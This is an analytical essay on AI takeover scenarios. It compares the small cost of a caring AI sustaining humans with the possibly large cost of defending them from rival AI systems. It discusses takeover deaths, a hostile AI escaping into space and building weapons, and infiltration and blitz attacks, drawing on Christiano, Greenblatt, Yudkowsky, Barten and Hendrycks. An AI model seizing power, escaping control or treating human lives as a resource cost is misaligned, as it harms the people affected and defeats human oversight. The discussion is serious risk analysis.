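# The cost of sustaining humans and the cost of defending them from other AI systems

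## What sparing humans would involve

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to hold most of the world's power one day, and they ask what would then happen to people. One common answer is that an AI system that valued human lives even slightly might keep everyone alive, because food, energy and living space for eight billion people would take a very small part of the resources an advanced AI economy could command. That answer covers only upkeep. If other powerful AI systems exist and place no value on humans, someone also has to stop them from taking the land people live on and the light that grows their food.

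A household can be cheap to feed while living on land that armed neighbours want. Suppose a family of four on a small farm spends $30,000 a year on groceries, heating and repairs. A rich relative who is mildly fond of them would readily pay that. Those expenses don't help predict the cost of guards, which could be trivial if the land is poor and the neighbours are busy elsewhere, or ruinous if the neighbours have a private army. If the relative owns the estate next door and already pays for patrols there, protecting the farm would only make the patrol route a little longer.

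### The two costs

The *sustaining cost* of humans is the food, energy and habitat needed to keep them alive and well if nobody attacks them, plus any industrial growth that an AI system gives up to preserve these. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, not counting farms or heating. This is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Forgone growth probably costs more. Factories that spread as fast as they can would wreck the human habitat, and an AI system that wants to avoid this may have to expand more slowly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which carry a warning that the subject is very speculative, treat this delay as the dominant cost.

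The total cost also depends on what counts as sparing people. Redwood Research ranks preserving the Earth as the most costly option, followed by keeping people alive in a shelter while industry destroys the biosphere, and then keeping them only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds that run on computers.

The *protection cost* is what it takes to stop other AI systems from harming humans or taking what they live on. Even AI systems that are not hostile could do this harm. Redwood Research observes that a fast industrial expansion would by default kill people as a by-product, and that it will happen if even some of the AI systems with power want it, unless they all coordinate or the others fight to prevent it. AI systems could also attack deliberately. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes a slow route and a fast one. In the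 slow route, an AI system gradually infiltrates the systems that society runs on and then launches a coordinated strike. In the fast route, a "blitz", it exploits existing weaknesses before anyone has deployed it. Protecting humans from both would require watching for infiltration over months or years and having defenses in place before a blitz begins.

A *caring AI* is an AI system that gives some weight, perhaps very small, to human survival and welfare. The word describes how the system would use its resources and implies nothing about feelings. A *rival* is another powerful AI system that gives no weight to humans and could use Earth's resources. The *caring budget* is the largest share of its resources that a caring AI would give up for humans. Call that share b, and let s and p be the sustaining and protection costs as shares of the same resources. The caring AI will pay for both only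 if

s + p ≤ b

Suppose, for illustration, that the caring AI's budget b is one millionth and the upkeep share s is one billionth. Upkeep then takes a thousandth of the budget. If the protection share p is also about a billionth, the budget covers both many times over. If p is one thousandth, protection alone takes a thousand times what the AI is willing to spend. The argument that upkeep takes few resources shows at most that s is smaller than b, and does not establish how large p is.

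### Several AI systems, none in control

The cost of defending humans from other AI systems would arise only if several AI systems more capable than humans existed at once, none had full control, and at least one gave some weight to human interests. This scenario is hypothetical, since no such system exists now and no present AI system commands an economy or an armed force of its own.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call a future with several such systems multipolar and a future with one dominant system unipolar. To compare them, they suppose that each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If a large population of systems survives, about ten percent are on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence as a junior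 member of a coalition, much as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar future for this reason. They concede that its main danger is that AI systems might fight long and fruitless wars with humanity as a "civilian casualty", and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one winner's values could be safer. The ten percent figure is an assumption, and the comparison does not show how many friendly systems it would take to protect humanity from the others.

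It is also uncertain whether several systems would survive each other's company in the first place. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a matter of timing. The first powerful system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower any undefended competitor. The second comes into existence after some lag and prepares a defence. The first system ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time

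and otherwise both remain. (This is a very simple case of a contest function, a formula that gives the chance of winning a conflict from what each side puts into it.) In one of their worked examples the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is nearly certain. In another the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3 percent.

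No one knows which example is closer to the truth, but the two philosophers make a provisional case that attacks will be quick compared with both defences and lags, which favours a single winner. That winner would have no rivals, so humans would depend entirely on whether it cared about them, and there would be no cost of protecting them from other AI systems. The assumed situation is therefore one possibility among several, and on this model it may not be the most likely.

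### What a rival could want with Earth

Nearly all of the Sun's light goes off into empty space. A *Dyson swarm*, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, enough to capture most of that light. Some writers instead describe a Dyson sphere or shell, a single surface enclosing the Sun, but the effect on Earth is much the same. The collectors would use the light and give off the energy again as heat, in the form of infrared. With collectors all around the Sun, the Earth would go dark unless the builder left a gap for it. The gap would be small, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Nobody has built any part of a Dyson swarm, but the idea illustrates where industrial growth could lead.

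One reason for an AI system to go that far is to get more computing power. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The paper also draws on the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that the number of calculations a computer can do each second has an upper limit proportional to its energy. Most of that energy is in the form of mass, so a system that could use more computing to pursue its aims would have a use for both matter and energy. Lloyd's limit is theoretical, and is little guide to what human or AI engineers could achieve in practice.

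Yudkowsky argues that an AI system with most of the Sun's light would still want the last sliver if even one of its aims, out of perhaps a hundred, always benefited from more energy. If the system had no preference for preserving Earth, letting sunlight through to Earth would be a small loss with no gain in return. The argument does not apply to a system whose aims can all be met with a fixed amount of energy, but Yudkowsky expects commercial competition to keep producing more driven systems.

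Earth's matter is also attractive, because collectors, factories and computers need solid material and the planet is a large supply close at hand. According to Redwood Research, expanding industry could kill people by boiling the oceans, stripping the biosphere for energy and material, or taking the planet apart. A rival could boil the oceans without wanting anything from humans or even paying attention to them.

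The *prize* is everything a rival would gain from a successful attack, including any strategic gain beyond matter and sunlight. The strategic gain could be large or zero. If the caring AI has factories on Earth, for instance, a rival that seizes the planet also weakens a competitor, and the value of that depends little on how much matter or sunlight the rival gets.

### Denial, punishment and the price of defence

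A rival that weighs gains against losses will attack when the value of what it would gain, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds what it would lose by attacking. There are two broad ways to change this calculation.

*Denial* prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a thief who would need twenty minutes with a noisy power tool to cut a heavy bicycle lock will probably fail, so he leaves the bicycle alone. The defences that Otto and SammyDMartin propose for computer networks, biological threats and physical infrastructure are largely forms of denial.

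*Punishment* prevents an attack by threatening the attacker with a loss larger than the gain. Some railways have no ticket barriers, so anyone can board without paying. But if the fare is $4, the fine is $100 and inspectors catch one fare-dodger in ten, dodging costs $10 on average and saves $4. A caring AI might similarly leave Earth lightly guarded and threaten to wreck a rival's factories elsewhere. This would work only if the rival has something to lose and believes the threat.

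The resources needed for denial depend a good deal on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to offset each unit an attacker spends. If a rival puts 300 units into an attack, the caring AI needs 100 units to hold it off at a balance of one third, and 600 at a balance of two.

The blog The Course Correct puts the attacker's cost first in the same ratio and illustrates it with invented countries. An invader from the plains wants half of a mountainous neighbour's territory, and the terrain forces it to spend three times as much as the defender, which gives a balance of one third when the defender's cost comes first. If the invader wants the whole country, the defender's small population has to spread out, and the balance rises to one. Against a different neighbour with an exposed coast, the defender has to spend twice what the attacker does. The balance therefore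 depends on the opponents, the objective and the terrain, so a general claim that technology "favours defence" does not settle what it would cost to guard a planet.

The analysis is more complicated when either side could strike first. In the same example, the mountain country has built its forces for attack, and the plains country would have to spend six units to offset each unit of an invasion. Multiplying the two balances, one third and six, gives two. The Course Correct interprets a product above one to mean that both countries do comparatively better by attacking, even though one of the invasions would be very expensive. A caring AI could also have to choose between trying to disable a rival in advance and waiting to defend Earth.

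The balance between offence and defence matters even if no one ever fights, because a defender has to spend resources on weapons to deter attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a small stock of arms is enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, the states' welfare falls and later partly recovers, so it is lowest at an intermediate balance. The states in the model arm to protect themselves, whereas a caring AI would arm to protect someone else, and only up to a small budget.

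### Three views of the protection cost

People who agree that sustaining humans takes few resources can still disagree about how much it would take to protect them. Some think protection would also take very little, because a rival would gain so little from taking Earth that a small effort would deter it. Others think the resources needed grow with the power of the rivals, since a defence has to withstand whatever weapons they could build. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* presents a strong form of this view. A third view is that protection comes with security the caring AI needs anyway, mostly from its *standing force*, the weapons and defences it already has for other purposes and can reuse with few extra resources.

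## The view that sparing humans costs almost nothing

### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system with no interest in people would destroy them. It could use the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and it would have a reason to stop people from building a second powerful AI system that might threaten it. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the argument needed an estimate of how many more resources the AI would get by killing humans. He guessed somewhere between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more.

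Most of that gain is time. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow industrial growth by closer to a month than a year. Even a short delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, because they are receding. Christiano considers the energy in living things negligible by comparison. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning every living thing on Earth would yield as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about ten days, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second.

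An AI system would gain so little by not sparing humans that even a faint preference for or against keeping them alive could decide the matter. Christiano therefore thinks the important question is whether an AI system would have such a preference. He defines an agent's "kindness" as the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker existing agents get what they want, where an agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He puts human kindness above one millionth, so an AI system could be a million times less kind than people are and still spend a trillionth of its resources on helping them.

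Soares accepts part of this. He thinks people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable, though possibly strange, future if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. Christiano allows that, if the AI system spent only a trillionth, people might survive only as stored copies of their minds, which it could run later. If it spent a billionth, he doesn't think they would have to die at all.

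Christiano has several reasons to expect a little kindness from an advanced AI system. Its preferences would probably be messy and varied, which makes kindness more likely to be among them. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to behave kindly towards them. And a preference this small would use so few of the system's resources that training would hardly select against it. He takes seriously the counterargument that evolution shaped human preferences while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He agrees that kindness would eventually disappear if it were a real handicap in enough of that training.

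None of this makes Christiano confident that people would survive. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, and he has listed several ways it could happen even if AI systems cared slightly:

- The AI systems might care a bit but fail to coordinate to avoid killing humans.
- Conflict during the takeover could kill a great many people.
- An AI system might be in a hurry, or might see little extra value in having vastly more resources later, so that a short delay would matter to it.
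- It might have preferences about humans, such as spite, that conflict with their survival.
- Preserving humans might turn out to be surprisingly costly.

He doesn't work out what could make preservation costly. An attack by another AI system might, and its cost has little to do with the length of the delay.

### The sunlight in watts

The calculation of what it would take to leave Earth its sunlight is much firmer, because it needs only geometry. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R and area πR². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The share that hits the Earth is therefore

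πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 billion metres. R / 2d is therefore about 0.000021, and its square is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little less than half a billionth. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure for the share of the Sun's energy that an AI system would give up by leaving a hole for Earth in its ring of solar collectors.

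The comparison below is in watts. The figures for the Sun and human energy use are rounded standard values, and the food figure assumes 100 watts per person.

| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All energy people use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

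The Earth gets more than 8,000 times as much energy from the Sun as people use for everything they do, and about 200,000 times as much as they need from food. Even if farms stored only a thousandth of the light that fell on them as food, feeding everyone would take about half a percent of Earth's sunlight. An AI system that let all of this sunlight reach Earth would leave people far more energy than they need to survive.

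Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested corrections. One noted that some of the collectors' waste heat would reach Earth on top of the normal sunlight, so the builder would have to direct it elsewhere or put up a shield, but thought this would take few extra resources. Another pointed out that an AI system able to surround the Sun could eventually reach other stars too, which would make Earth's sunlight perhaps 10²⁰ times smaller as a share of its resources.

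A third correction goes the other way. If the AI economy is taking the Earth apart to build collectors, someone has to manufacture the air, food and safe living space that the planet used to provide. An AI system that would pay a dollar for a person's survival might not pay for a place in an artificial habitat in space, or give up the material in the planet. The half-billionth therefore covers only the sunlight for an Earth that is still intact, and leaving the Earth intact would mostly mean accepting a delay.

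### The price of delay

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the resources AI systems would give up by sparing humans in his 2025 Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover. He assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. Keeping people physically alive would then probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could ultimately reach. Preserving the Earth would probably still take less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

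Greenblatt's estimate of a billionth and Yudkowsky's of half a billionth are similar by coincidence. Yudkowsky's is a share of one star's light, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic. Greenblatt's is a share of everything the AI systems could ever reach. It depends on how fast industry would grow and how much of that growth would harm people, neither of which anyone has measured.

How much an AI system would lose by sparing humans also depends on how patient it is. If it values resources 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 percent of everything it values, which is about four million times a billionth. Greenblatt lists such impatience among the cases where a slight motivation to spare people would not be enough. He adds that impatient systems would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

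Another of Greenblatt's exceptions is a race between AI systems that fail to coordinate. A third is neglect. Human organisations almost never do a good job on minor priorities that need few resources and have nothing to do with the rest of their work, and an AI system might likewise never get round to saving people even if it slightly preferred to. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely.

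He also puts rough probabilities on the argument. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not suffice. Together these give

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. There is also some chance, perhaps 30 percent, that the motivation would be large, meaning more than a thousandth of the AI systems' resources. Allowing for this lowers the 20 percent to about 15.

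All of these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. One reader who found the structure of the argument reasonable put the chance of AI systems caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with that figure lowers the final result from about 70 percent to about 10 percent, with no change in what it takes to keep people alive.

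Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would take few resources, but he still expects about half of all people to die if there is an AI takeover, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at around 25 percent. The takeover itself might also kill many people, because killing them makes it easier to seize or keep power. A small motivation to spare people would do little to prevent these takeover deaths, because sparing people at that stage could reduce the AI systems' chances of winning.

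### Whether any AI would care in the right way

Yudkowsky accepts that Earth's sunlight would be a tiny fraction of an AI system's resources, but he argues that this alone would not give the system a reason to leave it for us. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, and the same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. You could try to sell him something, but if all you have is a cookie, he can buy one for much less elsewhere. Similarly, people might have nothing to offer that an AI system could not produce more efficiently with their sunlight.

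Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of his wealth, which is far larger than Earth's share of sunlight. But he chose the causes he gives to, and the comparison was about a request he has no interest in granting. The comparison works against the view Yudkowsky was answering, that the solar system's size is enough to keep humans safe from AI systems that don't care about them at all. It has less force against Christiano and Greenblatt, who agree that somebody has to want humans to survive and think that somebody probably would.

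Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection to this more careful position in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that most ways of caring slightly about people would turn out badly for people. Humans who care about nature might still alter it, for instance by eliminating parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI system that wanted to preserve humans might alter them too. It might grant every wish that fit within a small budget, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

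Soares made a similar point to Christiano with an example about fish. He might be willing to spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world. But he would rather spend the same $5 on fish that would eventually grow into beings who understood friendship, whatever the fish wanted at the start. A small budget for helping others can therefore go to a similar goal that the giver likes better.

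Yudkowsky and Soares think having more AI systems would not help if none of them cared in the right way. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they grant that if developers knew how to make one system in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal and get humanity a tenth of the universe, but they think developers are nowhere near being able to do that. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start by assuming the same one-in-ten chance when they compare futures with one AI system and futures with many.

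Christiano replies that helping others acceptably is easier than this makes it sound. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you can ask them and try something else. You could also leave them alone, which requires no theory of what they would want if they were wiser. In his view, an AI system that cared about people in an ordinary way would notice that they did not want to be killed or remade. He also questions the idea that human kindness was a fluke. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history and psychology that made people kind. Christiano answers that if ten unrelated things can each push a species towards kindness, other minds will probably have some such influences too. He can imagine the chance of slight kindness in AI systems being 50 percent or somewhat lower, but finds a chance near zero absurd.

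The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI system would keep people around and warp them into something it preferred, and somewhat less likely that it would simply kill them.

Greenblatt's estimates already allow for some of this. He counts people as dead if an AI system changes them drastically without their informed consent, or makes uploads of them that they would object to on reflection. He puts the chance that AI systems would actively want to do such things, or to kill people outright, at about 8 percent for large numbers of deaths and 4 percent for extinction. He also argues that the system in charge need not care about humans itself, because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, might give it something in return for keeping them alive. This adds possible helpers, but it relies on beings that nobody has observed.

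The evidence on both sides is thin. Humans, the only example of a highly intelligent species, care a little about weaker creatures, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often other kinds of minds would. The arguments about training concern systems that don't exist yet. The cost of feeding and defending humans matters only if at least one powerful AI cares about them, which Christiano and Greenblatt think is probable and Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

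### What the estimates count

The estimates cover different things, and they are shares of different totals:

| Estimate | What the AI system gives up | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Christiano | What it would gain by killing humans, mainly faster growth | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ of its resources |
| Christiano | Keeping humans from becoming a serious nuisance | Much less than 10⁻¹² of its resources |
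| Greenblatt | Growth delayed in order to preserve Earth | Less than 10⁻⁹ of long-run resources |
| Greenblatt | Resources for keeping humans as uploads | About 10⁻¹² of long-run resources |

The table has no line for keeping other AI systems away from Earth. The only security expense it lists, in Christiano's second estimate, is for protecting AI systems from humans.

In the discussion under Soares's post, the researcher Carl Shulman comes closer to estimating the resources a defence would need. Soares had argued that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building another superintelligence. Shulman replied that an AI society could support several superintelligent police for every human. They would need few resources compared with the energy that human bodies use, and they could also staff the human habitat. But their main job would be to control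 people. Shulman describes them as copies of the same "impregnable" systems used everywhere else in the AI society, so he assumes the society is already secure. He doesn't estimate what it would take to secure it, or what would happen if some of its members wanted the habitat's land.

Greenblatt's figures for delay also leave out the resources needed to defend humans from other AI systems, because they measure what AI systems would lose in aggregate. If all of them waited a month, each would keep the same share of a very slightly smaller total, but if only one waited, the others could use the month to get ahead of it. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster adds almost nothing to what AI systems can collectively reach, but it can give one of them a much larger share, and a system fighting for its share may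 take whatever humans depend on. He doesn't estimate the resources needed to stop such a system.

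## The view that protection costs grow with rivals' power

Estimates of a billionth or less describe what AI systems would give up to spare humans if nobody interfered. Otto Barten, who wrote the 2025 analysis of offence and defence with SammyDMartin, starts instead from the weapons that a hostile system could build. His argument in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* is a quick draft that he says came from a few hours' thought.

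### The minimum viable defence

Barten imagines that people have built defensive AI systems that do what their owners intend. The owners might be companies, police forces, armies or governments, and they may lack the desire or authority to settle space. A hostile AI system then escapes into space and builds industry there. It could make a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large enough asteroid towards us to cause human extinction. Barten thinks defenders who had stayed on Earth could neither stop such an attack nor recover from it.

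He generalises this into what he calls a minimum viable defence theorem. If gathering resources can give someone a decisive advantage, the defenders must mobilise enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest.

Barten gives no formula, but a simple one shows how demanding the rule could be. Let M be the share of all resources that the defenders mobilise, and k the offence-defence balance. If a rival could turn everything left over into a single attack, the defenders would need

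M ≥ k(1 − M), or M ≥ k / (1 + k)

At a balance of one, where each unit of defence stops one unit of attack, the defenders would have to mobilise half of all resources. At a balance of one third, they would need a quarter. Even if each unit of defence could stop a thousand units of attack, they would need about a thousandth of all resources, which is a thousand times the budget of a caring AI that would give up one millionth. These figures are a worst case, because no rival could turn all the spare rock in the solar system into weapons, and the defenders could put most of what they mobilise to other uses while nobody was attacking.

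"Theorem" is too strong a word for the rule, because so much depends on the "if" at the start. Past some point, extra resources might bring no decisive advantage, for example because both sides could already destroy each other, and the rule would then require nothing further. Barten doesn't try to show where that point lies, and nobody has observed a conflict between AI systems on the scale of a solar system.

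He also applies the argument to technology. If a new invention could give someone a decisive advantage, the defenders must discover and build enough to withstand any weapon that others could still invent. This cost is harder to estimate because the defenders can't list weapons that nobody has thought of. If there are eventually no new weapons left to invent, research costs stop growing. Otherwise the defenders have to keep up indefinitely, and a single missed discovery could defeat them.

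Barten sees three possible responses. One is to pause AI development. Another is a "pivotal act", a single step by a well-behaved AI system that prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. The third is to give defensive AI to organisations that intend to expand into space and develop new weapons themselves. Under the third response, the systems protecting humans would have to expand about as fast as the systems threatening them.

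### Breaking a giant laser

A commenter on Barten's post replied that structures in space are easy to break. Tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite, and a device wide enough to focus a laser beam on the whole Earth would probably be thin and fragile. Defenders on the ground might wreck it with a projectile that takes far less energy and material than the laser. The commenter expected the side on Earth to have the advantage at first and perhaps lose it later, because a Dyson swarm could collect orders of magnitude more energy than anyone could generate on Earth.

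Barten tended to agree, but he didn't think it changed the argument, because a hostile system further out in space could still gather enough resources for a decisive advantage.

Both could be right. If the laser takes a million units of resources to build and the projectile takes a hundred, the balance is one ten-thousandth, which is excellent for the defenders. But a rival with a hundred times as much industry could build a hundred lasers, or surround one with decoys and guards, and the defenders would then need more projectiles. Fragile weapons reduce the resources needed to defend against an attack of any size, but defenders still need more as attacks get larger.

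The reply also works better for the laser than for the asteroid, because a large rock has no delicate parts and the defenders would have to push it aside or break it up. Anything the defenders built in space, including their own solar collectors, would be as easy to break as the rival's laser.

### Many targets, and fragile ones

Otto and SammyDMartin describe a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender must secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one of them. In the extreme case, which they call the single domain theorem, an attacker who wins in just one field, such as hacking or biological weapons, can take over even if the defenders succeed in every other field.

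Having to guard against many kinds of attack can force defenders to spend more than a rival, even if each attack takes less to stop than to launch. Suppose a rival has 100 units to spend and can choose among ten kinds of attack, each of which takes a third as much to stop, or about 33 units. If the defenders can't tell which kind is coming, and no defence works against more than one, they need about 333 units in total, more than three times the rival's budget. Defences that work against several kinds of attack would lower this total. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend overlapping layers for this reason, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They add that the layers fail if a short series of steps, such as escaping and getting a weapon of mass destruction, is enough for a takeover.

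Their estimates for particular fields, which they call speculative, mostly don't favour the defender. They think attackers currently have a strong advantage with biological weapons and a moderate one with cyberattacks, while the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

Some of the difficulties Otto and SammyDMartin describe apply to defenders who work for people and obey the law. An AI system working for the police, for example, could act only after someone had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory, while a hostile system could steal money and spread to any server it could hack. They acknowledge that lawful defenders would also have advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities. A caring AI that answered to nobody would not be bound by these legal limits, so this part of their case does not apply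 to it.

The biological estimate does carry over, because a pathogen that kills people does nothing to computers. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) argues that humans and their AI systems could generally copy whatever methods a rival used to gain influence, but it lists human fragility as a possible exception. A rival that doesn't value human life could release a plague or poison the air without damaging anything it cared about, and an AI system whose values depend on living humans couldn't respond in kind.

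Christiano counters that machines also depend on vulnerable infrastructure. AI systems need electricity, cooling and a supply of chips, and an attack on a rival's power stations or chip factories might harm it as much as a plague would harm humans. The comparison depends on how easily each side can spread its risks. An AI system can keep copies of itself in many places and restart after losing most of them, although it would still need working hardware somewhere. People can't be copied or restarted, but a caring AI could make a plague less dangerous by moving some of them into sealed shelters. Sustaining humans would then take more resources, but defending them would take fewer.

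The caring AI would also need its own power stations and factories, and would have to defend them, even if it didn't care about humans. Human fragility therefore adds to its defence costs only if protecting people takes extra measures. The added cost would be small if a cheap vaccine or air filter stopped most pathogens, but it could be large if new pathogens were much easier to design than to stop.

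### Falling behind in a race

Protecting humans might take a lot of a caring AI's resources even if no one attacked it. Greenblatt's exception for an industrial race without coordination applies if keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one system's resources.

This could happen through exponential growth. Suppose two AI systems have equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. If both wait a month to protect the human habitat, they remain equal, but if only one waits, its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third because the other has doubled.

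Slower growth makes waiting less harmful. If industry doubles once a year and one of two equal systems waits a month while the other keeps growing, its share falls from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. It still loses nearly 3 percent of what it would otherwise have had, which is almost thirty million times as much as losing one billionth. The loss would be permanent if both systems then grew at the same rate and eventually divided the available resources in proportion to their size.

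The caring AI might not save anyone just by delaying its own expansion, because the other system would keep expanding and its factories could still boil the oceans. The caring AI would also have to stop its rival, and the delay would have left it with less industry for doing so.

This exception is narrower than it looks, because the caring AI would need to slow its growth only near humans and could expand at full speed wherever this did them no harm. It could also give up preserving the Earth's surface and keep people alive in shelters. If sheltering people took a millionth of its industry, it would fall only slightly behind a rival. Shelters would also give the caring AI a smaller area to guard, though they would not prevent attacks.

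The two systems could also agree to wait, and the cost would then fall back to something like Greenblatt's figure of under a billionth. Both would do better under this agreement than if they raced and the caring one fought to stop the other. The agreement would still fail if either system couldn't check what the other was doing, or expected to gain a lasting lead by cheating. Greenblatt doesn't say how likely AI systems are to coordinate.

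### Whether competition would remove the caring

A longer race might change which AI systems exist. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour systems that spread at the expense of humans. He calls this behaviour "selfish", regardless of the system's intent. On this view, a caring AI is at a disadvantage because it devotes resources to humans, and systems that don't would replace it over time.

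Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. They would differ in their goals and abilities, people and AI systems would build new ones by adapting old ones, and the more effective designs would be copied more. If a hundred systems each set aside a tenth of their resources for humans and one of them stopped, it could use that tenth to build more factories. It would then grow faster than the others and could use the extra industry to make more systems like itself.

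Altruism does exist in nature, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people from AI systems:

- Animals help others that are likely to return the favour. AI systems might cooperate with one another for this reason, but humans would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate with each other and rarely with ravens.
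- Animals also help their relatives. In the standard rule from biology, a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to us.
- Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete groups whose members don't. But a group of AI systems that included humans would do better than one without them only if the humans added something useful.

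AI systems could therefore become more cooperative with one another without becoming any kinder to people.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much the caring AI spends. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as people use today, so an economy would have to double about 44 times to go from today's energy use to a complete Dyson swarm. Suppose a caring AI and a rival start out equal, and spending a given share of resources on humans slows the caring AI's growth by the same share. By the time the rival has doubled 44 times, the caring AI will have fallen behind as follows:

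| Share spent on humans | Doublings lost | How far behind the rival |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.000044 | 0.003 percent |
| One thousandth | 0.044 | 3 percent |
| One hundredth | 0.44 | 26 percent |
| One tenth | 4.4 | 95 percent |

A caring AI that spent a millionth of its resources on humans would be at almost no disadvantage, while one that spent a tenth would end up with about a twentieth of its rival's industry. Selection is therefore a serious problem if protecting humans already takes a large share of an AI's resources, but there is little reason to think it would eliminate protection that takes a tiny share. Christiano expects, for similar reasons, that training would hardly select against a very small preference for kindness.

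The table covers only a period of growth, but selection could continue after growth stopped, as systems took resources from each other or replaced their own older versions. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could go through thousands of changes an hour. If caring AI systems had a disadvantage of one millionth in each round of replacement, a million rounds would reduce their numbers relative to their rivals by almost two thirds. But most changes would not be a full round of competition with every other system, so the number of changes per hour probably exaggerates the speed of selection.

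A patient AI system could try to avoid the handicap by postponing what it cares about. If it wanted to fill a galaxy with sculptures, it could compete at full strength for a thousand years and start making them once it was secure. Protecting humans can't be postponed in the same way, because they have to stay alive in the meantime. The closest equivalent would be to store scans of people's minds and revive them later, which many people would not count as survival.

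Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this kind of selection. He also argues that AI systems could suffer from it too, because arms races waste resources and often leave nobody better off. The systems might therefore have their own reasons to agree on limits. An agreement would help humans only if some caring AI systems were still powerful when the parties made it, or if humans had enough power to insist on being included.

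### The largest possible attack

Under Barten's rule, the amount of defence needed depends on the largest attack a rival could mount. If A is the size of that attack and k is the offence-defence balance, the defence needs kA units of resources. The value of what is being defended doesn't affect this amount. Similarly, a wall that can stop a speeding lorry takes the same amount of concrete whatever the museum behind it contains.

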